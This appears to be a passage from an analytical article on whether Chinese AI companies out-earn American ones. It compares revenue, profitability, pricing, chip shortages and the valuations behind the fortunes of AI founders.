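If "earning money" means profit rather than revenue, China still doesn't clearly lead. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter and told investors that it was profitable on an adjusted basis, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. Adjusted profit leaves out some costs. With those costs included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, according to 24/7 Wall St., or about 3% of its revenue. Tencent lost four times as much money on its new AI products that quarter. Zhipu lost more than 2 yuan for every yuan of revenue in the first half of the year.

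Alibaba's profitable cloud business compares well with these, so the Chinese record is mixed. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. That half comes to roughly $108 billion a year, a third more than Anthropic's annualized revenue in October. If Anthropic stops growing, it could do much worse than Chinese companies that committed less.

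But ByteDance is a poor example of such caution. It considered capital expenditure of $70 billion for 2026, more than 17 times its annualized AI revenue in July, although some of the equipment will serve Douyin and TikTok.

### The best case for a Chinese advantage

China seems to trail America by much less in the use of its models than in revenue. ByteDance estimates that Doubao 2.1 Pro costs nearly 80% less than Claude Opus 4.6. If every Chinese model were that much cheaper than its American rivals, $20 billion of Chinese revenue would pay for about as much use as $100 billion at American prices. This comparison is rough because models differ in quality and a large part of Alibaba's revenue may come from renting out computers.

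Low prices can also win customers from American companies. Kimi K3 scored near the top of several benchmarks at a much lower cost than the leading American models, and Moonshot was discussing a 30% revenue share with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to 杨. Companies that host K3 commercially and earn more than $20 million from it within twelve months need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could therefore earn money from American customers who never deal with it directly.

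Chinese companies can also earn money from AI through apps that people already use. Someone who asks an assistant in WeChat to find a pair of shoes can buy them there, and Tencent can earn a fee or sell an advertisement to the shop. The user doesn't have to pay for the assistant. Tencent is testing an AI assistant called Xiaowei in WeChat and connecting it to the app's shops. About 30 million people use Xiaowei each day, though Tencent hasn't yet opened it to everyone.

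Alibaba is doing the same with its Qwen app, which handles tasks in more than 20 areas, including shopping and travel. Its Accio service, which helps merchants trade abroad, had 100,000 paying businesses in September, twice as many as in June. On Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, paid orders grew 29% in a year as the company added AI tools for buyers and sellers. 程 doesn't separate the effect of those tools from other causes.

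Tencent's advertising business provides the clearest figures on this kind of revenue. In the third quarter, sales in Tencent's marketing division rose 19% to 43.0 billion yuan, which the company attributes partly to better AI for advertisements and recommendations. But AI and purchases of short dramas also raised the division's costs. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell five percentage points to 52%. As a result, gross profit grew by only about 1.7 billion yuan, while revenue grew by 6.8 billion.

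This kind of revenue may well become large, and standard AI figures leave most of it out. But American companies earn it too, which weakens the Global Times claim. Google and Meta each have billions of users and sell more advertising than any Chinese company. Existing apps give ByteDance and Tencent an advantage over a start-up such as Moonshot, but not over Google.

### Price wars and willingness to pay

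Competition makes it hard for Chinese companies to charge more. The price cuts of 2024 were an early sign. According to Global Times, Doubao and rival AI companies competed for users in a "red envelope war" over the Chinese New Year holiday in February 2026. The name refers to the cash gifts that people exchange at the holiday.

Prices for the most capable models, however, have been rising. Zhipu's average price for access to its models doubled between January and the end of August, while its computing cost per token fell by about 80%, according to *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026). Customers still bought more than 40 times as many tokens. Zhipu also released a cheaper model, Flash, at about a tenth of the price of its GLM-5.2.

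These changes should have made Zhipu's sales very profitable. If it broke even on each token in January, charging twice as much at a fifth of the cost would give it a gross margin of 90%. Its actual margin on this business was 24.6% in the first half. Many of the improvements may have come too late to affect the half-year result, or Zhipu may have been paying for computers that it wasn't yet using fully. The second-half results should show which explanation is right.

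Judging by WorkBuddy, many Chinese users still pay very little. Tencent says WorkBuddy's users consume more than 100 trillion tokens a day, which makes it China's most heavily used AI product by that measure. At that rate, $500 million a year comes to about 0.09 yuan per million tokens, compared with 1.2 yuan for the cheapest kind of token from Doubao 2.1 Pro. Most of WorkBuddy's 10 million daily users are probably using it free or at a heavy discount.

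Chinese consumers do pay for other things online. In the third quarter, Tencent had 253 million paid subscriptions to services such as video and music, 5% fewer than a year earlier. Alibaba's 88VIP shopping program has about 66 million members, and its membership is still growing by more than 10% a year. The reluctance to pay seems specific to software, which many Chinese people and companies are used to getting free.

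American AI companies have benefited from business customers with large software budgets. Anthropic has 11,900 customers that each pay more than $100,000 a year. Together they pay at least $1.19 billion a year, which is more than DeepSeek's estimated revenue from all its users. The total is probably many times higher, since some customers pay far more than $100,000.

Chinese developers can avoid the problem by selling abroad. Moonshot has earned more overseas than in China since February, and more than 70% of its new users after K3's release came from outside China. Half of Seedance's revenue also comes from abroad. Chinese AI products can therefore compete internationally, but these sales are evidence against the idea that China's advantage comes from its huge domestic audience.

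### The shortage of chips

Chinese companies also lose sales because they don't have enough computing power. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. On July 19, two days after releasing its new model, K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new users, according to 钛媒体's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？*. Curry attributes the pause to a surge in demand, which suggests that Moonshot didn't have enough chips to serve more customers.

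Tencent has had to choose which of its businesses get chips. Its founder, Ma Huateng, said the cloud unit's margin improved in the third quarter partly because Tencent assigned more computing power to renting out chips and selling access to models. Chips that Tencent rents out can't run WorkBuddy or train its next model, so its AI revenue depends on the supply of chips as well as on demand.

Securing that supply is expensive. Tencent's capital expenditure rose more than sixfold from a year earlier, to 81.4 billion yuan in the quarter, and it also paid 86 billion yuan in advance for computing power. As a result, it spent 69.1 billion yuan more than it took in. Alibaba's outflow was 34.5 billion yuan, mainly because of spending on cloud infrastructure, according to 东方财富网's *阿里最新财报：云外部收入增长64%，下一代超节点产品计划明年一季度推出* (2026). Both companies can afford this because their older businesses, like ByteDance's,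 are profitable, and for now profits from games, shopping and advertising fund AI.

Chinese chips could ease the shortage. Zhipu already uses them to run more of its models, and Alibaba plans to mass-produce its new Zhenwu V900 chip in the first quarter of 2027. Neither company's results show how much cheaper or slower these chips are than the American ones they replace.

### Other AI fortunes on the rich lists

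Tian's other evidence was that founders of Chinese chip companies and of robot makers such as Unitree and AgiBot had also joined the rich lists. He described this as a structural repricing of Chinese technology. This fits poorly with his argument that revenue matters more than fundraising, because a repricing means investors are paying more for the same companies.

How much more they pay varies widely. MiniMax's market value in October was about 10 times its annualized August revenue, according to Sacra, while Moonshot was valued at 50 times revenue. Zhipu's market value passed 1 trillion in June, 财新网 reported, presumably in Hong Kong dollars, since its shares trade in Hong Kong. That would be about $128 billion, or 80 times its annualized August revenue. A founder's 20% stake in a company with $1 billion in revenue would be worth $2 billion at MiniMax's multiple and $16 billion at Zhipu's.

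Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is an extreme case. His DeepSeek shares would be worth 87% less if investors valued the company at 10 times its revenue instead of the proposed 75. The Standard called him three times richer than Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in a headline about Hurun's 2025 global list. OpenAI earned far more than DeepSeek, but Altman told the US Congress in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, so its revenue hardly affected his wealth.

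Chen Tianshi made his fortune from Cambricon, which designs AI chips. Global Times gives his wealth as 17.8 billion yuan, based on a January ranking, and says that Cambricon's market value had passed 1 trillion yuan by June 30. If both figures applied on the same date, Chen would own less than 2% of the company he founded. Either most of the increase in Cambricon's value came after January, or the figure for Chen's wealth is too low, perhaps by a factor of ten.

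Even with the right figure, Chen's wealth would be weak evidence of whether Chinese companies earn money by selling AI products. Cambricon earns its revenue from companies that buy chips to run AI, so Chen could become very rich even if those companies spent heavily on chips and never made a profit. American export controls also help Cambricon by keeping out competitors.

AI was the largest source of new wealth on Hurun's 2026 China list, according to Yicai Global, and the ten people who gained most accounted for more than half of the total increase. But the second-largest gain after Zhang's went to Chen Jianghua and Fan Hongwei, the couple behind Hengli Group, who started in textiles and chemicals and later began building oil tankers.
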